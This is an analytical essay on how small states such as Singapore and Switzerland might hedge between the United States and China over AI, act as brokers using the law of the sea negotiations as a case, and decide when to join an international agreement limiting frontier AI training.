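Hedging tends to become hardest when a small state most needs it. When rivalry between great powers is mild, each loses little by leaving a small state uncommitted. As rivalry grows, each worries more about what the other could gain from that state, so each offers more for its support and threatens more if it refuses.

Kuik's two sets of policies then begin to undermine each other. Washington may see the small state's trade with China as help for a rival, and Beijing may see its defence ties with the United States as preparation for war. Separating economics from security also becomes harder. The state needs a protector more urgently, but the most likely protectors are the two rivals, and each wants a clearer commitment before it will promise anything.

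Australia is a well-known example of a state that gave up hedging. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how it spent more than 20 years balancing its relations with China and the United States before it joined AUKUS, a security pact with the United States and Britain, in 2021. Korolev lists Canada alongside Australia as an ally that stopped hedging. He argues in *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire* that closer alignment isn't always safer, because AUKUS may deter China but also make Australia a more important target.

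Korolev advises small states to hedge cautiously and avoid the issues the great powers are fighting over. This advice is hard to follow in AI because advanced chips and frontier models are among the main things the United States and China are competing for.

### How much ambiguity will Washington accept?

The four countries meet the condition of no immediate threat in the usual military sense, since neither the United States nor China is threatening to attack them. They are more likely to lose access to AI, as users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. The US government had ordered Anthropic to bar only foreign nationals. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the company suspended the models for everyone because it could not check nationality in real time. A government could therefore lose access to a model even if it had done nothing wrong.

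American chip policy has left less room for ambiguity over time, though the change has been uneven. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that divided countries into tiers. Canada and 17 other close partners would have had almost unrestricted access to advanced chips, while Israel, Singapore and Switzerland would have faced limits on how many they could buy. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply with most of it.

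A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries are exempt, although the seller has to report the transaction. Amazon should therefore find it easier to bring new chips into Singapore than a Singaporean company would.

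The November rule also adds controls on chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The rule is meant to stop customers from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) expects sales to independent data centres abroad to get much closer scrutiny.

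Good relations with the United States did not keep Thailand or Singapore off the list, though Thailand is a treaty ally and Singapore had signed the Pax Silica declaration eleven months earlier. American ownership mattered more than the alliance or the declaration. The rule doesn't ban a Singaporean company from serving both American and Chinese customers, but it makes such hedging more expensive and gives American officials a say in which customers the company takes.

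Washington may also want diplomatic exclusivity. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, first reported by Reuters in August, to signatories of the June statement on AI opportunity. It warned that membership of Pax Silica was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan had joined that organization and also signed Pax Silica, a clear case of hedging. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter, so it is evidence of what some American officials want, but not yet of policy.

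### Are Chinese models a way out?

Chinese developers offer a partial alternative because they publish the weights of many of their models. Brookings describes these open-weight models as close to the frontier and very cheap to obtain. They are an unusually good hedge in that a government that has downloaded one can keep running it even if relations with Beijing break down, and can drop it without anyone's permission.

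Its main weakness is that it needs chips, and the most advanced ones are American. A downloaded model also becomes outdated, so a government that relies on Chinese models needs developers to keep publishing new ones. In July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had talked to Alibaba and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

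On 16 October, China published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It proposed prohibiting exports of 14 and restricting the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The prohibitions would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. China could also restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters. Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8-Max, two of China's leading models, are larger than that, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

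The draft has large exceptions. AsiaOne reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and that the controls would not cover technology already public. Exporters of open-source technology would get simpler licensing. Public consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared.

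These exceptions are of limited use to a hedging state. China's draft leaves online access alone, but the supplier can switch that off. Installing the largest models abroad would give a foreign government some independence, but the draft would control that. The exemption for public technology protects models a country has already downloaded, but not the ones it will want in two years. Still, the draft mainly regulates exports and does not penalise customers for also buying from Americans. China currently seems more willing than the United States to tolerate hedging in AI.

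Whether a country can reverse its ties depends on what it buys. Switching language models can be quite easy if the software was designed for it. Leaving a cloud provider is harder because, as Brookings points out, data builds up inside its systems, workers learn skills specific to them, and governments become reluctant to disrupt services people use. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle may together invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure, so new competitors will struggle to match them. Small states therefore still have a fair amount of room to hedge over models, but not much over the advanced chips in their data centres.

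### Can small states afford to keep a choice?

Brookings argues that middle powers should keep enough capacity of their own to choose between American and Chinese AI. It accepts that none of them can match the United States or China at every stage, from chips to applications, and it does not want them to cut useful ties. Under its "modular sovereignty", a country would have alternatives at the most important stages and accept dependence at the others, so that no single supplier could dictate its policy by threatening to leave.

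The plan concentrates on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other physical systems, where American companies are less dominant. China is already strong in robotics, so Brookings advises competing where buyers care more about who controls a system than about its price. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large investments and promise to buy from each other's companies. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, and even a small part of that could give new suppliers dependable customers.

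Cost is the most obvious objection to an independent coalition. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. Even with that money, the members would need American technology. Noetra, a Japanese project that Brookings considers a promising start, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could respond to the coalition with tougher chip licences or tariffs, or use its security ties to discourage members. Cheap Chinese models also weaken the commercial case for training another general-purpose model.

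A small state could probably afford its share if the coalition existed. If the total were $300 billion and the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Switzerland split it by GDP, Singapore would owe roughly $6 billion and Switzerland about $10 billion, which both could pay over several years. But neither could build anything comparable alone, and in a coalition they would have little control over what the larger members built. Brookings names Canada, but not Israel, Singapore or Switzerland, among the countries that might join later.

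A more modest version makes more sense for small states. They could store good open-weight models, keep enough computing power at home to run essential services, and insist on contracts that let them move their data. Brookings recommends similar measures as part of its larger plan. These measures would help a government cope with a sudden loss of access, but they would not replace the best American models.

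Keeping options open could also conflict with limits on frontier AI. The shared projects that Brookings suggests include major training runs, which such limits might prohibit. A government that had invested in one of these projects would want a high threshold or an exemption, while one that had settled for storing and running existing models would have much less to lose.

### What a hedger would do about limits on frontier AI

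The table shows what hedging theory predicts about an agreement to limit frontier AI, assuming the small state wants to keep its ties to both great powers.

| Who backs the agreement | Broad principles | Binding limits |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, without China | Approve, if the text is not aimed at China | Delay, or refuse if members must cut ties with China |
| China, without the United States | Approve, if the text is not aimed at the United States | Delay, or refuse if members must cut ties with the United States |
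| Other countries, without either great power | Approve | Delay until both great powers seem unlikely to punish members |
| Both great powers | Approve | Join early |

Approving principles is easy, and by Lim and Cooper's test it would not count as hedging, but binding limits would require a government to refuse particular customers. Under an American-led agreement, for instance, Singapore might have to stop Alibaba from using data centres there for a large training run. Beijing could reasonably see that as taking sides, and Singapore could not easily undo it.

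A hedger would probably ask for more technical work, a long transition and an easy way to withdraw rather than reject such an agreement outright. A free-rider might make the same requests, but money for inspectors should win it over, whereas a hedger would care more about an assurance that the other great power did not object.

Hedgers can join an organisation led by one bloc if they are free to join the other's as well, which qualifies the prediction that they will refuse any agreement run by one bloc. Southeast Asian hedgers supported the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank while continuing to help American forces stay in the region, and Kazakhstan's two memberships follow the same pattern. Exclusivity matters more to hedgers than who is in charge, so an American-led restraint regime would attract more of them if it let members keep their ordinary AI trade with China.

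If Washington and Beijing both backed the limits, joining would no longer mean choosing a side. Staying out would annoy both, and either could withhold chips or models. A hedging state would then be safest joining quickly, perhaps even before both powers had ratified. Singapore ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention soon after the United States and China did, which fits this logic.

Such joint backing is more plausible than it was. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne. None of these measures limits the training of frontier models. A hedging state would also have to believe that the cooperation would last, because if one great power withdrew, the remaining members would be left in the other's bloc. That state would therefore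 have good reason to insist on a withdrawal clause even if it signed early.

An American-led agreement without China would be the best test of whether a country was hedging or sheltering. A state that relied on American protection would probably join promptly, while a hedging state would probably wait for China to join.

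## What does a small state need in order to broker between great powers?

A hedging state keeps up ties with both great powers to protect itself. It can also use those ties to gain influence as a broker, by carrying information between the two, proposing terms or checking facts for both. Brokerage appeals to small states because it requires neither an army nor a large economy. But it works only if the great powers want to close a gap that they can't easily close themselves, and both trust the broker.

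### Where a broker's influence comes from

The idea comes from research on people competing in business. In *Structural Holes*, the American sociologist Burt (1992) gave that name to gaps between people who could benefit from dealing with each other but have no direct tie. Someone connected to both sides hears about opportunities early and has some control over what each side learns. Burt found that managers with many such gaps in their networks often got promoted faster. But women and junior men did better by building their networks around one well-placed partner who helped them gain entry. By analogy, a small state might achieve more through a recognised position, such as the chair of a conference, than through its own contacts.

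A broker can profit by keeping two parties apart or setting them against each other (*tertius gaudens*, "the third who benefits"), or can bring them together (*tertius iungens*, "the third who joins"). *Structural Holes and Brokerage*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds the conduit, who only passes on information or ideas. Keeping the United States and China apart would be reckless for a small state, since either could punish it. Bringing them together is safer, but if the broker succeeds, the two will have a direct tie and may no longer need it.

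*Brokering change* (Goddard 2009) brought this research into the study of world politics. Goddard argues that an actor's position in a network, not its attributes or interests, lets it bring about change. Some networks are too stable for this, but others contain contradictions that a broker can exploit, for example by "yoking" together previously separate groups. On this view, Singapore's chance to broker comes from its ties to both Washington and Beijing, not from its wealth or good intentions.

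However, a position between great powers gives a state only the opportunity to broker. *How Do Brokers Broker?* (2016) notes that researchers had shown many benefits of being a broker but had little evidence of how brokers obtain them. That research was about people in organisations. Governments are less likely than a busy manager to depend on a go-between for information, because they have intelligence services and embassies.

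### Five things a broker can do

Diplomats use "mediation" for several quite different jobs. The table separates five of them.

| Job | What it requires | What the broker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting talks | Security, discretion and decent relations with both sides | Publicity and goodwill, but rarely a say in the result | Iceland hosted Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1986 |
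| Carrying messages | Access to senior officials, accuracy and secrecy | Early information | Switzerland represented American interests in Cuba from 1961 to 2015 |
| Drafting compromise text | Expert negotiators and usually a formal role | Influence over the terms | Tommy Koh of Singapore at the law of the sea conference |
| Certifying facts | Technical skill, access to sites and protection of secrets | A lasting role, if both sides rely on the findings | Norway worked with Britain on ways to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads |
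| Promoting a norm | Credibility, partners and patience | A reputation, and influence over what others consider acceptable | The Nordic countries on aid and conflict resolution |

Hosting is the easiest of the five and gives the least influence. Iceland had less than two weeks to prepare for the 1986 summit and took no part in the discussion of nuclear weapons. Drafting and certifying give a small state more influence because the great powers have to respond to something it has produced.

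Promoting a norm differs from the other four because the promoter wants a particular result. Ingebritsen (2002), in *Norm Entrepreneurs*, describes the five Nordic countries as militarily weak and economically dependent states that campaign for new standards on the environment, conflict resolution and aid, and calls their influence "social power". In a later book, *Scandinavia in World Politics* (2006), she attributes this influence partly to their legitimacy and domestic politics, which fits poorly with Goddard's claim that position matters more than attributes. *Ideas and Norms in Swedish Peace Policy* (2013), like Ingebritsen's work, argues that promoting norms helps some small states gain more influence than their size would suggest.

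A state that has campaigned for a norm may have trouble acting as a neutral broker later. Canada helped create the landmine treaty without the United States, but a government that had campaigned for strict limits on frontier AI would find it hard to persuade American officials that it was impartial.

### What Tommy Koh changed

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) is one of the best-documented cases of a small-state diplomat brokering a treaty. One of its hardest problems was who could mine manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep ocean floor beyond any country's waters. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, wanted a new International Seabed Authority to control the mining and share the proceeds. The United States wanted reliable access for its companies. The main disagreement was between a superpower and a coalition of weaker states, not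 between the two superpowers.

In the late 1970s, Koh chaired the group that negotiated what miners would pay the Authority. Progress was almost impossible in a room with 164 states, and the conference opposed smaller official groups. According to his lecture outline, *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, Koh began with about 140 delegations, then moved to about 30 experts, and finished with four negotiators, from Argentina, Mauritius, Pakistan and the United States. The first three represented the Group of 77.

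India wanted companies to pay for mining rights and the United States refused, but both compromised after reviewing a computer model built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to LitCharts' *Law of the Sea Conference*, which summarises an account in the negotiation guide *Getting to Yes*. According to the guide, Indian delegates learned that a big fee, due years before a mine earned anything, would keep companies away, while American delegates learned that companies could afford a smaller one.

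In *The computer as mediator*, Sebenius (1982) examined four negotiations that used such models, including this one. If a model appears independent and credible, negotiators can say the analysis convinced them instead of conceding to an opponent. Sebenius warned that a model may be irrelevant when the parties disagree about basic values.

This limit became important after Reagan took office in 1981. The new administration spent a year reviewing the draft treaty, then set out six objectives for seabed mining. By then Koh was president of the whole conference. The State Department's *Report of the United States Delegation* (draft, June 1982) describes the final session from the American side. That March, the delegation presented a book of amendments, and the Group of 77 resisted negotiating on them.

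On 23 April, a week before the session ended, Koh made himself an arbiter between the two sides. For a day and a half, American, Soviet and Group of 77 negotiators argued their cases to each other and to him. The State Department calls these the only substantive negotiations of the session on the seabed mining rules. American officials were explaining why they had voted against the treaty, so they had reason to portray the Group of 77 as stubborn but little reason to exaggerate what Koh did.

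Koh then revised the text with other conference leaders. They guaranteed the largest consumer of seabed minerals a seat on the Authority's council, to satisfy the United States. They also raised the support needed for a later review conference's amendments to take effect from two-thirds of the parties to three-quarters, and made the text more favourable to production. The two sides had been exchanging formal statements until Koh intervened, so they would probably not have made these changes alone in the time left.

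Koh's other contribution was a compromise for companies and governments that had already invested in exploring the seabed. The industrialised countries, the Group of 77 and a group of eleven Western states had each produced a draft, and Koh built his own from all three. Under his draft, registered investors would get the exclusive right to explore their sites, and an automatic right to a mining contract once the treaty took effect (Koh 1983, *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea*). A multinational consortium could register even if only one of its members' home countries had signed.

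### Why the compromise failed in 1982

None of this won over the United States, whose delegation decided that the revised text met none of Reagan's six objectives, demanded a recorded vote and voted no. The treaty passed on 30 April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. Israel, Turkey and Venezuela also voted no. Multinational Monitor (1982) quotes Koh as "slightly incredulous". He had argued that the treaty's limits on production would have no practical effect for the foreseeable future, but the chief American delegate objected that the rules interfered with market forces. As Sebenius had warned, expert analysis did little to settle a dispute about principle.

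Koh's effort to satisfy the Americans also caused trouble with the Soviet Union, which complained that it would have to sign the treaty before its miners could register, while American companies could register through a partner whose country had signed. The UN's legal counsel agreed with the Soviet Union about what the text meant, but Koh refused to change it. The Soviet Union and most of its allies abstained in the final vote, probably partly because of this dispute, so Koh may have lost Soviet support without gaining American support.

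The eleven Western states, which included Canada and Switzerland, had even less success as brokers. After a week of drafting, they offered a package of amendments as a basis for negotiation. According to United Nations records, Canada's delegate told the conference that the eleven were acting in the interest of consensus. The United States thought some of the proposals useful and others far too weak. The Group of 77 insisted that the United States accept the package as the complete list of subjects for negotiation. The United States refused, and no serious talks followed.

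These governments had no agreed authority to mediate, and some had interests of their own. For example, their package did not address the American objection to production limits, and those limits suited Canada, a major nickel exporter. The United States still drew on their proposals in its own later amendments, and Koh used their draft on existing investors. But the eleven could only submit ideas, while Koh, as president, could call the parties to a meeting and issue a revised text.

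The mining dispute took another twelve years to resolve. *Law of the Sea Forum* recounts that informal consultations under the UN Secretary-General led to a new agreement in 1994, which appeared to have removed the obstacles to general membership. The United States signed that agreement but never joined the treaty. A set of documents published by the International Seabed Authority (2022) includes a draft from August 1993 known as the "Boat Paper", after the picture on its cover. Delegates from developed and developing countries wrote it without naming their governments, so that others could discuss it without appearing to accept an opponent's proposal.

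Koh's reputation survived the American vote. Talks on the environment and development stalled in 1992 because developing countries doubted the chairman's impartiality, and all the parties agreed that Koh should take over. He insisted on much smaller groups, and they finished the declaration two days later, according to Harvard Law School. The parties evidently wanted Koh himself, which also counts against the theory that brokerage depends only on a state's position, and a government cannot easily pass that trust on to his successor.

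Singapore acted as a broker and still joined the treaty, but it was not an early party. It signed on the first day, in December 1982, and ratified in November 1994, one day after the treaty took effect.

### Tran's argument about AI

In *Brokerage in the Black Box*, Tran (2026) makes the most direct case that less powerful states can broker between the United States and China on AI. The paper is about "technological swing states", which have substantial technical capacity and ties to both great powers but cannot impose rules on everyone else. Tran argues that these states gain influence because advanced AI systems are opaque.

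Tran expects AI systems to remain opaque, partly because it is hard to explain what a model does. In one well-known experiment, an image classifier mistook huskies for wolves because there was snow in the background. Tools for explaining a model's output usually work after the fact, and different tools can produce contradictory explanations of the same output. Companies and governments also have commercial and security reasons to keep their systems secret.

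Tran reasons that if nobody can establish trust by looking inside a model, governments will rely on procedures such as audits, certification and mandatory disclosure. The analogy is with medicine, where regulators approve drugs after trials and monitor them afterwards, even when nobody fully understands how they work. Relying on procedures shifts authority towards whoever runs them. When the great powers cannot verify each other's capabilities or promises, a capable third country could certify systems or translate between American and Chinese rules.

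Tran describes three strategies, each with one main case:

- **Delay and hedging (South Korea).** South Korea is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their Chinese factories. Tran argues that delay bought time for investment decisions and made it costlier for either great power to push South Korea too hard.
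- **Selective alignment (Singapore).** Singapore works with different partners on different subjects without joining any of them across the board. It has undersea cables, data centres and a framework for governing AI that dates from 2019. Tran thinks its audits and certificates carry weight across Southeast Asia because so much of the region's data passes through the country, and because partners cannot check the underlying models themselves.
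- **Normative intermediation (India).** India tries to change what governments think AI rules are for. As host of the G20 summit in 2023, it promoted development and inclusion alongside safety. It also adapts principles agreed with the United States, Japan and Australia for countries with less capacity to regulate.

Tran uses network theory to think about countries' positions, without building a mathematical model or measuring how central each country is. The paper relies on case studies and process tracing, in which a researcher follows a sequence of events to see how a cause produced its effect.

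The case studies do not establish that brokerage works, because each was chosen to illustrate a strategy that Tran considers effective, and none covers a state with similar advantages that tried to broker and failed. Tran also often treats a state's position as evidence of its influence. Singapore hosts cables and data centres, for example, but this does not show that any government changed its AI rules because of a Singaporean certificate.

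The paper also does not trace any concession between the United States and China to any of the three countries. South Korea's waivers come closest because they were a real American concession, but Seoul won them for its own companies and did not settle anything between the great powers. Washington also announced in August 2025 that it would end them. Tran cites South Korea's top-tier status under the Biden administration's chip rule as further protection, but that rule no longer existed when the paper came out. India may well have changed the language of later AI discussions, but its effect is hard to isolate because many developing countries wanted the same language.

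The theory also has a gap, because a model that is opaque to American and Chinese experts is just as opaque to Singaporean ones. Tran answers that good procedures can replace understanding, as they do with medicines. But a drug regulator can keep a product off the market, whereas Singapore can't stop an American company from training a model in Texas. A limit on training would also depend mostly on checking chips, electricity use and records, which inspectors can do without understanding how a model reasons. Secrecy is a better reason to want a third party, because neither great power would readily let the other's officials into its data centres.

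Tran acknowledges several limits. The paper is an initial exploration of three selectively chosen cases. It gives little attention to the European Union, companies, standards bodies or campaign groups, and leaves out other technological powers such as Canada, Brazil, Indonesia and the United Arab Emirates. Tran does not claim that a more central position directly produces more leverage, or that the three governments consciously planned these strategies. Tran also calls for later work to turn the concepts into testable propositions. The paper is therefore a useful source of hypotheses, but weak evidence that Singapore could bring Washington and Beijing to an agreement.

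### Do the United States and China need a broker?

Great powers often settle the most important points themselves. Singapore's Tommy Koh chaired the UN conference that adopted the 12-mile limit on territorial waters, but in an interview republished as Marina Civil's *Tommy Koh on undersea sabotage*, he said the limit was the compromise that the "G-2", the two superpowers, could agree on.

Brokerage between superpowers failed more clearly in arms control. In April 1962, Sweden and seven other non-aligned countries proposed a way to break the deadlock over a nuclear test ban. An international commission of scientists would study suspicious tremors, and a country could invite it to inspect. The proposal was ambiguous about whether a country could refuse an inspection, which made it acceptable to both Washington and Moscow as a basis for talks but left their main dispute unsettled. In July 1963,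 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks in Moscow to agree on a narrower treaty, which did not need the inspections because it did not ban underground tests.

The United States and China already have their own channels for discussing AI, so they do not need a small state to introduce them or carry routine messages. Burt's theory suggests that a broker's best opportunities would arise when one side is uncertain about something, such as whether the other is keeping a promise. A small state could still help in three ways.

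The simplest way for a small state to broker is to provide a neutral venue. This can matter when relations are so bad that a trip to the rival's capital would look like a concession. But many countries can offer a secure hotel and a good airport, so a host that tried to influence the terms could quickly lose the talks to another city.

Trusted testing would be more valuable and much harder to replace. In a warhead-inspection project that began in 2007, Norway and Britain developed equipment that could measure a sensitive object and display only whether it passed, so that inspectors would not learn how the weapon worked. An AI inspectorate would need something similar to confirm that a training run was below the agreed limit without exposing a company's methods or a model's weights.

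Both great powers would have to trust the tester's people and equipment. That could be difficult for Singapore, because China may ask whether a founder of Pax Silica would resist American pressure to share what it learned from the tests. Switzerland might seem more independent to China, but it also depends on American technology, and its formal neutrality would not protect the data from hackers.

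The third possibility is for the small state to draft the text, so that neither great power has to be seen proposing it. An American president might find it hard to defend a limit that China had suggested, and Chinese leaders would have the same problem with an American proposal. A Swiss or Singaporean draft could contain much the same terms and be less embarrassing to accept. This helps only if both governments privately want a deal and their main problem is how it would look. It would not help much if Washington objected to international limits in principle, as it did to the seabed rules in 1982.

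International organisations could also do all three jobs. The UN Secretary-General, not a small state, convened the talks that settled the mining dispute in 1994. A small state's best route may therefore be to supply the chair, the laboratory or the first draft for a larger organisation. This would be consistent with Koh's career, though the individual and the institution would get much of the credit.

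### How to recognise real brokerage

Governments tend to describe any meeting they host as bridge-building, so outside observers need evidence that they can check:

- **Both great powers asked for the broker or gave it a job.** A formal mandate is the clearest sign, as when the parties to the 1992 environment talks agreed on Koh. An offer to mediate does not count.
- **The broker's wording survived.** Researchers can compare the final text with each side's earlier drafts. A new inspection procedure that appeared first in a Swiss draft would be good evidence, while a general sentence about responsible AI would not.
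- **A great power changed its position after the broker acted.** The change should be specific, such as a higher or lower training threshold, and should have no more obvious cause, such as an election or a private American–Chinese meeting the week before.
- **Both sides used the broker's findings.** If American and Chinese officials accepted a Singaporean laboratory's report in a dispute, including when it went against them, the laboratory would have real influence.
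- **The great powers came back.** Repeated requests suggest that the broker provided something they could not easily get elsewhere.

Koh's work in 1982 passes the test on wording but fails the most demanding test, because the concessions he obtained did not change the American vote. Attendance figures, group photographs and thanks to the host are not evidence of brokerage. The AI summit planned for Geneva, or a statement of research priorities such as the Singapore Consensus, would count as brokerage only if it led Washington or Beijing to accept something it had previously refused.

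## When does it pay a small state to join early?

Tommy Koh's drafts gave Singapore more influence over the law of the sea than its size would suggest, but few small states get to chair a treaty conference. The others can try to influence an agreement on frontier AI by committing early, meaning before the United States and China have both joined or before the agreement takes effect. Whether early commitment is worthwhile depends partly on what a government could gain by waiting, and to a surprising extent on the treaty's detailed terms, such as when it takes effect and how members can leave.

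### The case for going first and the case for waiting

An early joiner mainly gains a say in the rules. Treaties leave many details for later, such as how inspectors count chips and who pays for inspections, and the first members settle most of these. Latecomers usually have to accept their decisions, much as Iceland adopts EU single-market rules without a vote.

Early membership can also bring jobs and seats on governing bodies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, only citizens of member states can work as inspectors, and only members can sit on the executive council. Supporters in Washington used this argument in early 1997, before the United States had ratified. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April, five days before it took effect. But states that join slightly later can also benefit. Singapore ratified about three weeks after the convention took effect, and one of its laboratories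 still joined the inspectorate's network.

Reputation is a less certain gain, because a state can raise a treaty's odds of success by signing and still get no credit. Many people know the landmine ban as the Ottawa Treaty, after the Canadian capital. Burkina Faso's ratification, the fortieth, triggered the treaty's entry into force, but hardly anyone remembers that.

A state that waits may get better terms. The industrialised countries that stayed out of the 1982 Law of the Sea treaty got its mining rules rewritten in 1994. A latecomer also learns from other countries' experience, for instance whether inspectors leak trade secrets or whether a training threshold is out of date within a year. And if the great powers never join, a state that waited will have avoided pointless restrictions on its own companies and universities.

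Limits on AI may become harder to enforce the longer states wait to adopt them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, warn that delay makes it more likely that chips will spread widely, that the supply chain will lose its bottlenecks, and that AI will start to speed up its own development. An agreement could therefore become unworkable while a government waits for better information before joining.

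### A simple condition

A rough formula shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a state joins early if

*d*·*V* + *r* > *c* + *w*,

where *V* is what a successful agreement would be worth to it, *d* is how much its early signature raises the chance of success, *r* is the gain from shaping the rules, *c* is the cost of committing early, and *w* is what it would gain by waiting. The numbers that follow are only an illustration.

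Let *V* = 100, *r* = 2, *c* = 1 and *w* = 3. If the state's signature raises the chance of success by one percentage point (*d* = 0.01), the left side is 1 + 2 = 3 and the right side is 4, so the state waits. If its signature adds five percentage points (*d* = 0.05), the left side is 7 and the state joins. If it adds two (*d* = 0.02), both sides equal 4 and the state is indifferent.

In the first case, the state waits even though it values success at a hundred times what it would lose by joining early, because its own signature makes too little difference. A government that holds back may therefore be just as worried about AI as one that signs.

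The drafters of an agreement can influence most of these terms. With *d* still at 0.01, the state would join if *r* were above 3, perhaps because founding members got the first seats on the council. It would also join if *w* were below 2, perhaps because the founders had credibly refused to offer latecomers a better deal.

A government can use the formula only if it can estimate each term, and *d* is especially hard to estimate. It could even be negative. If most of the first signers were American allies, one more ally might strengthen Beijing's suspicion that the agreement was a Western club. In that case, an early signature from Singapore could do more good than one from Canada.

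### Minimum participation clauses

Many treaties take effect only after enough countries have ratified them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals. A minimum participation clause like this can raise *d*, because one state's ratification may decide whether the treaty takes effect.

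How much it raises *d* depends on the other countries. Suppose a treaty needs 15 members to enter into force, 20 countries are considering it, and each of the other 19 has an independent 70 percent chance of joining. The chance that exactly 14 of them join, so that the last state's signature brings the treaty into force, is about 19 percent. If entry into force would raise the chance of success by 25 percentage points, that signature adds about five points (0.19 × 0.25), which is enough to make the state join. But if each of the others had a 95 percent chance of joining, they would almost certainly reach 15 without it, and *d* would be close to zero.

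A pivotal state can also demand something in return for joining. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if it was ratified by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not reach that threshold without Russia. In May 2004, the EU agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification. The protocol took effect in February 2005. In the illustration, a state with *d* = 0.05 would still wait if it expected to gain more than 6 by holding out. Canada, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland would each lack Russia's leverage unless the entry-into-force clause counted something that the country had a lot of, such as data centres.

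A clause can also name the countries that must ratify before an agreement takes effect. If an AI agreement required both the United States and China, a small state could ratify early and have no obligations until they did. That would remove most of the cost of joining early and much of the reason to wait. With *c* = 0 and *w* = 1, the state in the illustration would join even at *d* = 0.01. Other states would also learn less from its signature about how much it was willing to give up.

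If a treaty can take effect only after every country on a list ratifies it, each of those countries has a veto. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 listed countries, including Canada, Israel and Switzerland but not Singapore. Canada and Switzerland ratified within about three years, but Israel has only signed. The treaty has never taken effect, because several of the 44, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Early members still benefited from the worldwide monitoring network built by the treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna, which detected North Korea's nuclear tests. An AI agreement could similarly set up a testing and inspection body before its main limits applied.

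### Treaties that hold without an enforcer

Members can leave a treaty after it takes effect, and there is no world government to stop them. The economist Scott Barrett calls a treaty self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

A small example shows why such treaties often have few members. Suppose 20 identical countries can each practise restraint. A country that does so loses 5, but every country, including itself, gains 2, so none would do it alone. If all 20 did, each would gain 40 and lose 5, for a net gain of 35. But a country that left the treaty would still gain 38 from the other 19 and lose nothing. The others can reason the same way, so membership shrinks until only three are left.

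At that point, each member gains 6 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would each gain only 4 while still giving up 5, so they would leave too, and the first to leave would lose its net gain of 1. The three therefore stay, while the 17 outsiders each gain 6 and give up nothing. All 20 are far worse off than they would be under full cooperation.

In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett explains that the Montreal Protocol escaped this trap because its members agreed to restrict trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. In the example, suppose that each member's trade restrictions cost every outsider 0.5, leaving aside the members' own losses. Joining has a net cost of 3, because a country pays 5 and gets 2 back from its own restraint. Once seven countries have joined, staying out costs an outsider 3.5, so every remaining country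 prefers to join. A minimum participation clause could get the treaty past that point by delaying all obligations until, say, eight countries had ratified.

Trade restrictions should work well for AI because so few companies make the most advanced chips. Members could deny outsiders chips, cloud services or frontier models. But a government with strong reasons to stay out may accept the loss. The Chemical Weapons Convention has barred members from trading certain chemicals with non-members since 2000, and Israel has still not ratified it.

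The bigger difficulty is that most leading chip designers and cloud companies are American. A coalition could make exclusion very damaging if the United States were a member. Without the United States, it would be threatening to withhold chips and cloud services that its own members mostly have to buy from American companies.

### If the United States and China lead

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, propose an agreement that relies on this advantage. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until it can be built safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could later admit states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to keep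 it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

Other countries would still matter. By their estimate, an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pact between the two countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer did. They therefore want the agreement to cover every country, and ask members to accept far-reaching obligations:

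- **Training:** Members would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring.
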